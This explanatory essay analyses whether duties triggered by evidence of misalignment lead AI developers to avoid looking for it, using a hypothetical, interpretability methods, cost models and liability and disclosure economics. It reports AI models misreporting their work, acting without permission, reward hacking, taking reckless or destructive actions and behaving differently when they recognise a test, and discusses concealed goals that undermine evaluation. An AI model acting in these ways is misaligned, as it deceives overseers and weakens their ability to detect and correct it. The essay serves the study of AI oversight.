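# Do obligations triggered by evidence of misalignment discourage AI developers from looking for it?

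## What is strategic ignorance, and how could a misalignment trigger cause it?

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to acquire information because having it would bring burdens or duties. The sociologist Linsey McGoey argued in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can be an asset to institutions because it helps them deny liability after a crisis. A similar worry applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Under some safety commitments and laws, a developer must delay, retrain, report or withdraw a model once it finds evidence that the model is misaligned. Because finding this evidence triggers the expenses of responding, a developer may be able to reduce them by looking less for misalignment.

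A misaligned model has goals or dispositions that its developer did not intend and that could lead it to act harmfully. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies it to any behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended, even misreading the context and advising someone to walk to a car wash. The worry about strategic ignorance concerns graver cases, since nobody would hold back a release over an error that minor.

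### A model six weeks from release

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. Four of its researchers work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. In a few dozen records of the model doing coding tasks, they find that the text looks innocent but the internal computations resemble those that usually accompany deception. The model may be concealing a goal, or the researchers' tool may be reacting to something harmless, such as code that handles fraud reports.

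The company has published an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. If its staff confirm evidence of concealed goals, it will hold the model back until they have found and removed the cause. That condition is a misalignment trigger because evidence of misalignment sets off the duty to act. The delay and the repair are the safety response, meaning what the company must do to reduce the danger. Nobody in this story threatens the company with a sanction, such as a fine or an award of damages, but the safety response is expensive enough by itself.

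Checking the signal would take four people three weeks and a lot of computing power. The company would lose that work if the signal were a false alarm, and if it were real, the company would also lose its launch date, some months of revenue and perhaps a large part of the training run. The team lead asks for the three weeks. A manager correctly says the signal is inconclusive and moves the team to the next model.

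The company had earlier chances to look less. A year before, its executives could have decided against having an interpretability project, and nobody would have seen a signal. They could have approved a project with one researcher and too little computing power to examine every model before release. Or they could have set a narrow question, such as whether this model scores worse than the last one on a fixed list of two hundred prompts, rather than whether it conceals any goal. McGoey, in the University of Essex's *ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), counted refusing to ask the right questions among the ways people turn ignorance to their advantage. Even now, the team can discuss the signal in a meeting and write nothing down, so that no report reaches the people who decide whether the promise applies.

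None of this requires a lie, and every step has a respectable excuse, because research teams are always short of people and computing power.

The stakes in the story are realistic. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI tested for misalignment and gave up a release because of what it found, so a developer can resist the incentive to avoid such findings. But OpenAI described faults in the model's behaviour that users would probably have noticed themselves, whereas a concealed goal might have gone undetected for much longer.

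### What an interpretability search consists of

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list layer by layer until it produces the next word. Here, *h* is the list at one layer.

A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect passages in which the model is honest and passages in which it deceives, record *h* for each, and fit weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w·h* is high for the deceptive passages and low for the honest ones. Then they compute the same sum on new text. A probe targets only the concept they built it to detect, and it can pick up other differences between the two sets of passages instead.

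With a feature dictionary, researchers need not choose the concept in advance. A separate network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild *h* as a sum of a few entries from a very long list:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, or feature, and nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any given word. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongly active. Anthropic built such a dictionary for a layer about two-thirds of the way through its model Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

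An active feature proves little, since features for suspicion will also be active when a model summarises a detective novel. So researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracting it, and checking whether the behaviour changes. In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour then rose modestly in its automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic inferred that the model might take part in harmful misuse somewhat more readily in real use than in tests. It also offered an innocent explanation, that noticing a test is just part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and remarked that the innocent explanation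 should not be hard to test.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to stop there, but the case is typical of interpretability work. The developer could always run another experiment, and it decides when to stop. It also chooses the layer, the version of the model, the transcripts and how many features anyone reads. No standard procedure determines these choices. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the report released with the model), Anthropic described its use of feature dictionaries and two other interpretability methods as experimentation.

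Competition also affects how deeply developers search for misalignment. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues for catching misalignment through repeated audits during training. It advises developers to investigate more risks, and in more depth, if they have reasonable assurance that others are not already taking much greater risks. That advice may well be sensible, but it also gives a developer in a close race a principled reason to investigate less deeply.

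Outsiders can hardly tell how thoroughly a developer has searched for misalignment. Anyone can test a released model's behaviour by using it, but examining its activations requires the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which developers of closed models don't release. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's own account. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they withheld. If an account contains nothing on interpretability, readers cannot know whether the developer searched and withheld the result or never searched.

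### Capability triggers and misalignment triggers

Most if-then commitments have been triggered by a model's capabilities rather than by evidence of misalignment. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. His main example is a model that could talk a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

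Karnofsky (2024) proposed six tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, all of them AI capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study also used capability thresholds.

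Karnofsky's scheme does include misalignment, but in the mitigations a tripwire might require rather than in the tripwire itself. One of these mitigations is assurance against "rogue" AI, meaning a strong plan for avoiding, countering or detecting misaligned power-seeking. This difference greatly affects a developer's incentive to look for misalignment. If a capability triggers the obligation to provide assurance, a developer that searches too little will lack what it needs for release, whereas if evidence of misalignment is the trigger, searching little leaves the developer free to go ahead.

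Capabilities are also harder to overlook than misalignment. A developer wants to know how well its model writes code or finds flaws in software because customers pay for those skills, and if its own tests missed one, users would soon discover it. Concealed misalignment has no such commercial value, and it may stay hidden during testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a model with a misaligned goal would probably have an incentive to undermine the evaluation. For the release at hand, finding misalignment only burdens the developer, although a developer that cares about the harm misalignment could cause, or fears being blamed for it later, still has reasons to look.

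That cost varies. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model earned its training reward without doing the task properly. According to *Putting up Bumpers*, adjustments to fine-tuning, the later stages of training, partly fixed the problem. Developers have little reason to avoid a finding like that. The essay also allows for a much worse case, in which every warning sign means throwing away large parts of an expensive fine-tuning run and starting again.

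Simple tests are also more informative about capabilities than about misalignment. Karnofsky reasons that a model that fails an easy chemistry test will almost certainly fail at the harder task of guiding an amateur through making a weapon, so a low score is reassuring. But a model that behaves well under light questioning may behave badly under heavier pressure, and CSIS notes that the most concerning behaviours have appeared only in purpose-built stress tests. A shallow search for misalignment therefore tends to find nothing, whether or not the model is misaligned.

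Developers can skimp on capability tests too. Karnofsky points out in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. To find out, the developer has to give experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can from the model. Developers also have little commercial reason to look hard for skill at weapons advice, Karnofsky's example, because it wins no customers. Capability testing still differs considerably from misalignment testing in this respect, but only in degree.

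### Evidence that convinces nobody

In April 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take strong action. One of his examples is a deception probe that gives higher readings when researchers offer the model a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks that even if theory and experiment supported the method extremely well, the people who would have to approve such action would want to see bad behaviour they could understand.

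Greenblatt still sees a use for internal methods, which can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, and can help show why a model acted badly. Anthropic used them for the second purpose in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

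Greenblatt's claim is a plausible forecast about what will persuade people, but no experiment supports it. At a developer with a misalignment trigger, the manager in the hypothetical could use it to argue that the team should stop because a probe reading will convince nobody. Yet the three weeks of follow-up might connect that reading to behaviour that people could see. Greenblatt also cautions that researchers who push hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. This is sound advice on method, but the manager could also use it as an excuse to stop early.

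He allows an exception for well-enforced commitments that a developer has made in advance, which could even be legally binding contracts. Internal evidence could trigger these without convincing sceptics. But then the reading itself costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to stop one step earlier and not run the probe.

### What strategic ignorance is not

A developer may fail to find misalignment because nobody yet knows how. In 2024 Karnofsky called the science of detecting such behaviour young and thought it unclear when anyone would be able to do it reliably. A team that searches hard with weak tools and finds nothing is not strategically ignorant, because it did not choose to remain ignorant.

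In concealment, by contrast, the developer has the knowledge and hides it, as when it confirms the concealed goal and keeps quiet. An employee can leak a report, and a court can order the company to hand it over, but neither can reveal the result of an experiment that nobody ran. The unwritten record in the hypothetical falls between concealment and strategic ignorance, because the researchers know of the signal but the people who must act on it do not. Criminal law has a narrower concept, willful blindness, which requires a belief that the fact is highly probable.

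Reasonable limits on spending are the hardest to separate from strategic ignorance. No company can run every experiment, and Brown, Dana and colleagues, in *zoo of models of deliberate ignorance*, set aside as the "boring case" the person who goes without information because it costs too much. *Information Avoidance*, a review of the economic and psychological research by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), counts someone as actively avoiding information only if they know it is available and would decline it even if it were free. It adds that people can use the expense of a test to justify, to themselves or to others, a refusal that had other motives.

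For the manager in the hypothetical, the question is whether the team would still have moved to the next model if the check had not required the three weeks or the computing power. An outsider who sees only the budget cannot answer that. A better clue would be whether the company pays for equally expensive checks when the results cannot delay a release.

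## When does it pay a developer not to look?

The manager in the hypothetical weighed three weeks of work against a launch date. Comparing expected costs shows when a company in that position saves money by not looking. (An expected cost is a cost multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.) To start with, suppose the company acts as one person and cares only about money.

### The developer's calculation

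Let *p* be the chance that the AI model is misaligned, and *e* the detection probability, meaning the chance that a search finds misalignment if it is there. The developer sets *e* through its search effort, and *c*(*e*) is what a search of that quality costs. After a finding, the developer must pay *K*, the cost of the obligation. Misalignment that nobody detects causes harm with probability *h*, and the developer then loses *L* in damages, lost customers and whatever else it suffers itself. Its expected cost is

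*c*(*e*) + *p*[*eK* + (1 − *e*)*hL*]

Rearranging the terms gives

*c*(*e*) + *phL* + *pe*(*K* − *hL*)

Searching cannot change the middle term. The last term falls as *e* rises only if *hL* is greater than *K*, so the developer has a reason to search only if the harm it expects to suffer from a hidden fault exceeds the cost of the obligation. It then searches until a little more detection costs as much as it saves, which happens when *c*′(*e*) = *p*(*hL* − *K*). If *K* is greater than *hL*, the developer minimizes its costs by not searching at all, even if searching is free, so it avoids information even in Golman and colleagues' strict sense.

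The calculation for society is the same, except that *H*, the loss to everyone including the developer, replaces *L*. A finding benefits society if *hH* is greater than *K*, so the developer's interest conflicts with society's whenever *K* lies between *hL* and *hH*.

The chance of misalignment, *p*, does not change the result of either comparison, only how much is at stake. When *K* exceeds *hL*, not looking saves the developer *pe*(*K* − *hL*) plus the cost of the search, so it saves more when it suspects misalignment more strongly.

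### An example with invented numbers

Suppose *p* is 5%, *K* is $2 billion, *h* is 10%, *L* is $5 billion and *H* is $100 billion. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

If the AI model is misaligned and nobody finds out, the developer's expected loss is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. If the developer finds out, it pays $2 billion, so the finding costs it a net $1.5 billion. Society avoids an expected loss of $10 billion for the same $2 billion, a net gain of $8 billion.

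Now suppose a search costs $30 million and has a 60% chance of finding misalignment if it is there. Before anyone knows whether the model is misaligned, the expected costs are:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $25 million | $100 million |
| Society | $500 million | $290 million |

The search makes society $210 million better off but leaves the developer $75 million worse off. Only $30 million of that loss pays for the search itself, so a government grant covering the whole research budget would not persuade the developer to look.

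The conflict disappears if the obligation is cheap or extremely expensive. If *K* were below $500 million, the developer as well as society would gain from a finding. If *K* were above $10 billion, the response would cost more than the harm it prevented, and society would also be better off without the finding.

### False alarms and repairs that fail

The calculation so far assumes that a search never flags an aligned model as misaligned and that the response removes the danger completely. Neither is likely with present methods.

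Suppose a search that catches every misaligned model also flags 5% of the aligned ones, and the duty applies to every flagged model. The developer then pays $2 billion unnecessarily in about one case in twenty, which adds $95 million to its expected cost. Leaving aside the price of the search, its expected loss from looking rises from $75 million to $170 million, and society's gain falls from $400 million to $305 million. False alarms therefore strengthen the developer's incentive not to look, and if the search flagged more than about 21% of aligned models, society would also be better off if the developer didn't look.

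A developer can reduce false alarms by limiting the duty to confirmed evidence, as the company in the hypothetical did. But it then has an incentive to skip the follow-up work that could confirm a signal. Suppose the first signal raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to 50%. A conclusive check now costs the developer $750 million on average, up from $75 million before the signal. The developer's incentive to stop is therefore strongest just after a researcher has found something suspicious, when the check would also be far more valuable to society than before.

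If the response only halves the chance of harm, society's gain from a finding drops from $8 billion to $3 billion and the developer's loss grows to $1.75 billion. A response is worth more than $2 billion to society only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than two percentage points. Retraining could also remove the signs that the researchers' tool detects while leaving the hidden goal in place. The developer would then have paid for a repair that did not work, and the next search would be less likely to reveal the failure.

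### Why the binding duty matters

Without the commitment, the developer can respond to a finding however it likes, so it will either pay *K* or accept the expected loss *hL*, whichever is smaller. A finding is then worth *hL* minus the smaller of the two. This value is never negative, because the developer can always act as if it had learned nothing, so looking can leave it worse off only by the cost of the search.

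A binding duty removes that freedom, so the finding is worth *hL* − *K* to the developer, or minus $1.5 billion in the example.

This does not yet show that the duty makes anyone less safe. With the example's numbers, a developer without the duty would release the model even if it knew the model was misaligned, so it would have no financial reason to pay for a search either. The duty does harm when the developer would otherwise have searched for misalignment and responded with a cheaper measure. Suppose that restricting who may use the model costs $200 million and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. The restriction saves a developer without the duty $400 million in expected losses, so a finding is worth $200 million to it after the cost of the restriction. Before it knows whether the model is misaligned, it would pay up to $10 million for a perfect search. Society gains $7.8 billion from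 a finding followed by this partial response, almost as much as the $8 billion from the full one. If a commitment requires the full response, the developer stops searching and society gets neither benefit.

A weak promise discourages searching less than a strong one, but it is also less likely to produce the response. If breaking the promise would cost the developer only $300 million in lost reputation, it will break it rather than pay $2 billion to respond, so a finding costs it just $300 million.

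### When knowledge raises the damages

Finding misalignment can cost a developer money even if it has made no commitment, because a court may treat it more harshly for having known. Suppose a written record of the misalignment would raise the developer's loss after an accident from $5 billion to $15 billion. Its expected loss from releasing the model would then rise from $500 million to $1.5 billion. That is still less than the $2 billion cost of the response, so the developer would release the model, and the finding would have raised its expected loss by $1 billion. If the record raised the loss after an accident to $25 billion, the developer would pay for the response instead, and the finding would cost it $1.5 billion, the same as under the commitment.

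The argument that knowledge cannot hurt holds only if nobody else reacts to what the developer knows. Courts do react, and regulators and the public would too if the developer had to disclose its findings.

The legal scholar Ben-Shahar (2005) argued that liability weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn more about the risks of products already on sale. His opening example was the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The *Wall Street Journal* expected a flood of lawsuits. A manufacturer that discovers such a risk loses future sales and also gives past customers evidence for claims they might never have brought. For an AI developer that studies a model after release, such claims would likewise add to *K*.

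In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan predicts that the threat of lawsuits will discourage the companies building the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on the same companies to discover those risks. His claim is about incentives, and the calculation supports it only where knowing about a risk adds enough to the damages or where the safety response is expensive enough.

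### What the firm knew and what it should have learned

So far the developer's loss *L* has been the same whether it searched carefully or not at all, but courts can make the loss depend on the search. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) analyses how different liability rules affect a firm's decision to find out whether its activity is dangerous. The firm first chooses whether to learn, then how much to spend on precautions.

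Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its precautions fell short of due care, the standard set by the court. Shavell showed that strict liability leads a firm to gather the right amount of information and take the right precautions. A firm that must pay for all the harm has the same costs as society, so in the calculation above *L* equals *H*.

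Results under negligence depend on how the court treats ignorance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, separate four versions of the rule:

- Under "complete" negligence, failing to become informed is itself negligent, whatever precautions the firm took.
- Under "unconditional" negligence, the court demands the precautions that would be right for a firm that had learned the facts.
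- Under "conditional" negligence, the court does the same, but only if the facts were worth learning.
- Under "actual information" negligence, the court demands only the precautions that were right given what the firm in fact knew.

The first three rules hold a firm responsible for what it should have learned, while the fourth depends on what it actually knew. In the example, suppose the search is free and perfect, courts award full damages of $100 billion, and the only available precaution is the $2 billion response. A developer that has not searched faces a 5% chance that its model is misaligned and a 10% chance of harm if it is, so the expected harm is $500 million. Spending $2 billion to prevent that would be wasteful, so it is reasonable for a developer that does not know whether its model is misaligned to release it. Under the actual-information rule, that developer owes nothing if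 disaster follows.

| Liability rule | Developer stays ignorant | Developer learns | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have learned | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |

The $100 million is the expected cost of the response, a 5% chance of having to pay $2 billion. Under the first two rules in the table, the developer gains as much from learning as society does. Under the last rule, ignorance is a complete defence, so a finding costs the developer the full $2 billion.

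Ignorance does not always save a developer money under actual-information negligence, however. Suppose the chance of misalignment were 30%. The expected harm from releasing an unexamined model would be $3 billion, so even an ignorant developer would have to pay the $2 billion for the response. A developer that looked would pay only if it found misalignment, or $600 million on average, saving $1.4 billion. The incentive reverses at 20%, where the expected harm equals the cost of the response. Above that level, the developer searches in the hope of clearing its model and avoiding that cost. More generally, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, information has negative value for risk-neutral firms if informed firms spend more on precautions, on average, than an uninformed firm would have to.

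A negligence rule can also encourage firms to search too much. A firm that learns the facts and takes due care pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway, and the victims bear those losses. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell concluded in another 1992 paper that negligence therefore gives firms too strong an incentive to become informed. This effect doesn't appear in the example because the response there prevents all harm.

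Judging a developer by what it should have learned is also difficult in practice. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, that a court cannot include a precaution in its standard of care if it cannot observe it, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A firm chooses such precautions correctly under strict liability, because it pays for the harm it causes, but not under negligence. Much of an interpretability search is similarly hard to observe. A court could see whether the developer had an interpretability team, but it would struggle to decide how many features the team should have examined or what another month of work would have revealed.

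That is a strong argument for strict liability, but Shavell notes that courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI because it takes more account of the benefits models bring to people other than their developers. He would add a malfunction rule that would let victims take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had behaved much like a human committing a serious wrong. Victims of a misaligned model would then have less need to reconstruct the search the developer should have run. Even so, he concludes that liability after the fact is in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers investigate risks properly.

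Insurance can weaken the incentive to look even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a risk-averse firm that can buy full cover at a fair price. If the firm doesn't look, it pays a steady premium based on the average danger. If it looks, it may learn that it is in the group that costs more to insure. In the example, looking would replace a certain $500 million premium with a 5% chance of a $2 billion bill. That is $400 million cheaper on average, so only a very risk-averse firm would refuse to look. A large company probably wouldn't refuse, but a company that a $2 billion bill would ruin might.

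Bajtelsmit and Thistle also show how an insurer could solve this problem. It would charge every client the same premium and pay a rebate to those that learned their activity was dangerous and took the extra precautions. An AI developer with such a policy could afford to find misalignment because the insurer would in effect pay for the safety response. But the insurer would have to verify the developer's precautions. The analysis also assumes perfect information and courts that make no mistakes, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle expect errors in either to reduce the value of learning.

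### Liability in hindsight

Courts can go further and judge a product by facts that emerged after the manufacturer sold it. In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, Ben-Shahar (1997 working paper, published in a journal in 1998) examined the incentives this creates. He observed that courts often admit information learned from a product's use, even if science could not have supplied it when the product was made, though the law was unsettled. His main example was asbestos litigation.

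In the present calculation, a developer no longer benefits from ignorance if courts judge its design in hindsight. If an AI model causes harm and investigators then find a concealed goal, the court treats the design as unreasonable whether or not the developer looked for the goal. The developer then pays for undetected misalignment much as it would under strict liability, and searching becomes worthwhile. Unless the court awards extra damages for having known, a written record of knowledge also hurts the developer less, because the court would have held it liable without one.

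Hindsight works less well when no available method could have detected the concealed goal. In that case, *e* stays at zero however much the developer spends, so the threat of liability cannot improve the search and only makes releasing the model more expensive. That may be useful if the model is very dangerous, but it could also keep a beneficial model off the market. Interpretability methods can detect some things and not others, and they improve from year to year. Hindsight would give developers a reason to improve them further, while a court that considered only the methods available at the time would not.

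### Bankruptcy, rivals, leaks and conscience

All of these liability rules assume that the developer can pay. In the example, *L* must exceed $20 billion before a finding is worth having under a binding duty. A developer with only $15 billion in total can't lose more than that, so no award of damages will make it look. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell identified two weaknesses of liability, which are that the injurer may be unable to pay and that victims may never sue. If victims sued only half the time and damages were the developer's only loss, *L* would have to exceed $40 billion. Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, partly because regulators lack knowledge of the risks. That lack of knowledge is a serious problem here because the developer controls most of the evidence.

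Competition usually makes *K* larger. A two-month delay costs little if no rival is close, but the developer may lose a large share of the market if another company is about to release a comparable model. If close competition doubled *K* to $4 billion, a finding would cost the developer a net $3.5 billion. Much of the extra $2 billion would be revenue that moved to the rival, which is not a loss to society. Competition can therefore make the developer more reluctant to look without making the finding any less valuable to the public. The finding is less valuable, however, if the rival's model is just as misaligned, because customers who switch to it remain in danger.

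The risk of exposure can either discourage or encourage looking. A developer that doesn't look has no finding to leak. But users, outside researchers or an accident at another company may reveal the misalignment anyway. Suppose the developer would then have to withdraw a model that customers already depended on, at a cost of $4 billion. Looking before release is cheaper if the chance of such exposure is above about 43%. This may help explain why a company would test for visible faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra but neglect a concealed goal.

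Many people who work for AI developers also care about safety for its own sake, and a little of this concern is enough to change the result of the calculation. In the example, a developer that counted each dollar of other people's losses as about 16 cents of its own would gain from a finding, so it would want to search if the search was cheap enough. But concern for safety can also raise the perceived cost of delay. A developer that believes its rivals are more reckless may see losing ground to them as a danger to the public, and add that danger to *K*.

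Finally, a developer may need the finding to make its product work. If misalignment makes a model lie about having finished tasks or cheat on coding problems, customers will complain, and the developer must understand the fault to repair it. In the example, a finding would pay for itself if the repair brought in more than $1.5 billion from better performance. It could also pay for itself if a cheap repair brought *K* below $500 million, as long as the commitment let the developer release the model once it had fixed the problem. These motives are probably strong for faults that spoil ordinary work, such as the reward hacking in Claude 3.7, but they are much weaker for a concealed goal that doesn't affect everyday performance.

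## Does a duty to disclose findings reduce the search for them?

A duty to disclose is milder than a duty to delay or retrain. The developer can keep selling the model if it publishes what it found, so it loses money only if others, mainly customers, react badly to the finding. Economists have studied such duties since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products. Their results depend heavily on what buyers conclude when a seller discloses nothing.

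### What buyers infer from silence

Suppose every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it, and buyers know this. The seller of the best product will publish the proof, because otherwise buyers would take its product for an average one. The second-best product is then the best of those whose sellers have kept quiet, so its seller publishes too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product is silent, and buyers correctly infer that its product is the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and if it always held, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

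*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of disclosure in markets for AI systems, notes that unraveling, in which sellers disclose because buyers would take silence as a bad sign, is often incomplete. For instance, makers of healthy foods tend to volunteer nutrition facts, but makers of unhealthy foods often don't.

In 1985, Ronald Dye offered one explanation of why company managers can withhold bad news from investors. If investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with none. This is possible only because some managers really are uninformed. Investors will value the company a little less because of its silence, but they won't assume the worst.

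### When the seller chooses whether to test

Neither argument explains why a seller has information in the first place. Suppose 10% of products are flawed, and at first nobody knows which ones. A sound product is worth 100 and a flawed one is worth 20, so an untested product sells for the average value, 92. A test reveals whether a product is flawed, but buyers cannot see whether a seller has run one.

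Now suppose a law requires sellers to publish the result of every test, and they all obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay it 92. A seller that tests gets 100 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, which also averages 92. Testing doesn't raise its average price, so it won't pay even 1 for a test.

Without the law, buyers who expect sellers to test will suspect that a seller that discloses nothing is hiding a flaw, and will pay only 20. An untested seller can't prove that it hasn't tested, so it tests and publishes the result if the product is sound.

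| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure, suspicious buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the seller is silent | 92 | 20 |
| Average price if it tests | 92 | 92 |
| Gain from testing, before the cost of the test | 0 | 72 |

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) called this dependence on the law paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." They assumed that testing is free. In the example, a seller that must disclose its results is indifferent about running a free test, so a small cost or a dislike of risk is enough to deter it from testing.

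They also doubted that buyers always gain from being informed. If sellers can test only after production, the results change prices but cannot improve the goods. Buyers and sellers may then both prefer not to know the quality if buyers value extra money more when they own a better product, because informed buyers would pay the most when they value money the most. This part of the analysis fits AI badly because a developer can retrain a model after testing it, and much of the harm from misalignment could fall on people who never bought the product.

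Under voluntary disclosure, the incentive to test also depends on whether buyers are suspicious of silence. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) models a market in which sellers pay an intermediary for tests. The model has a second possible outcome, in which nobody tests and buyers infer nothing from silence. In the example, silent sellers would then get 92. A seller could still test secretly, then publish a sound result and sell for 100, or hide a flaw and sell for 92. The average would be 99.2, so the seller would pay up to 7.2 for the test. If the test costs between 7.2 and 72, the market can settle on everyone testing or on nobody testing. A young industry with expensive tests and no habit of running them could easily end up with nobody testing.

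Mandatory disclosure deters testing less when the seller can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a repair costs 20 and makes a flawed product worth 100, and the seller can prove that the repair worked. The seller then gains 60 by finding a flaw, so a test is worth 6 on average even when disclosure is mandatory.

### More testing, but hidden results

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product will cause, some more cheaply than others. A firm that has looked can prove what it found. Buyers know the average harm but not whether a given firm has looked, so a firm's silence is ambiguous, as in Dye's model. The harm falls on buyers, and in the basic version firms owe no damages.

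Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the sellers cannot test and the other half can do so at a cost of 5. Nobody tests if disclosure is mandatory, but every seller that can test does so if disclosure is voluntary. Of every 100 sellers, 50 are then silent because they could not test and 5 because they found a flaw. Buyers cannot tell these two groups apart, so they pay about 85 for each of the 55 products, which is their average value.

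Compared with mandatory disclosure, voluntary disclosure thus raises what a seller gets after finding a flaw from 20 to 85, and lowers what a seller that never tested gets from 92 to 85. Both changes make testing more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell proved that, throughout their model, firms acquire more information when they may keep quiet. Firms may still test under mandatory disclosure, because knowing how harmful their product is lets them choose a more profitable price.

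Either rule can be better for society. In the paper's numerical examples, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, and finding out which costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

- If 80% of products do the lesser harm, the firms with cheap tests use them under both rules. Mandatory disclosure is better, with a net social benefit of 0.79 per buyer against 0.70, because buyers also see the bad results.
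- If only 25% do the lesser harm, information is worth 0.175 to a firm that must publish it, which is less than even the cheap test costs. It is worth 0.218 to a firm that may keep quiet, so half the firms test, and the net social benefit rises from 0.150 to 0.163.

The gain in the second case comes entirely from firms whose products do less harm, which can prove it and sell to people who would otherwise have stayed away. More harmful products sell as they would have without testing. This gain is a poor argument for letting AI developers keep quiet about misalignment, because the point of searching for it is to catch dangerous models. More searching would help with those models only if developers repaired the faults they found or held the models back. Polinsky and Shavell left out that possibility, since firms in their model cannot make a product safer after learning about its risks.

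The analysis also covers liability. Under negligence, firms take due care and owe nothing, so the results are the same as without liability. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference, but only if the firm can pay, because buyers then expect full compensation and don't care about the risk.

The threat of a lawsuit over withheld bad news can also work as a disclosure duty. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) found that this threat leads firms to volunteer less good news, because silence reassures investors when firms must disclose bad news. They nevertheless concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

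### How well the models fit AI developers

Unraveling would require customers to know that a developer had searched for misalignment. Customers can assume that a developer has tested its model's capabilities, but not that it has done interpretability work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on what they publish, found that the companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It suggested that companies publish capability results to attract customers, but that reporting risks could bring lawsuits. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their safety mitigations work. The other companies may have had bad results or no results, and customers cannot tell which, as in Dye's argument.

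Mandatory disclosure has a similar problem with enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Finding out would be harder if researchers discussed a suspicious signal in a meeting and wrote nothing down. If a developer could hide its findings without getting caught, the law would do less to discourage searching, but it would also lead to less disclosure.

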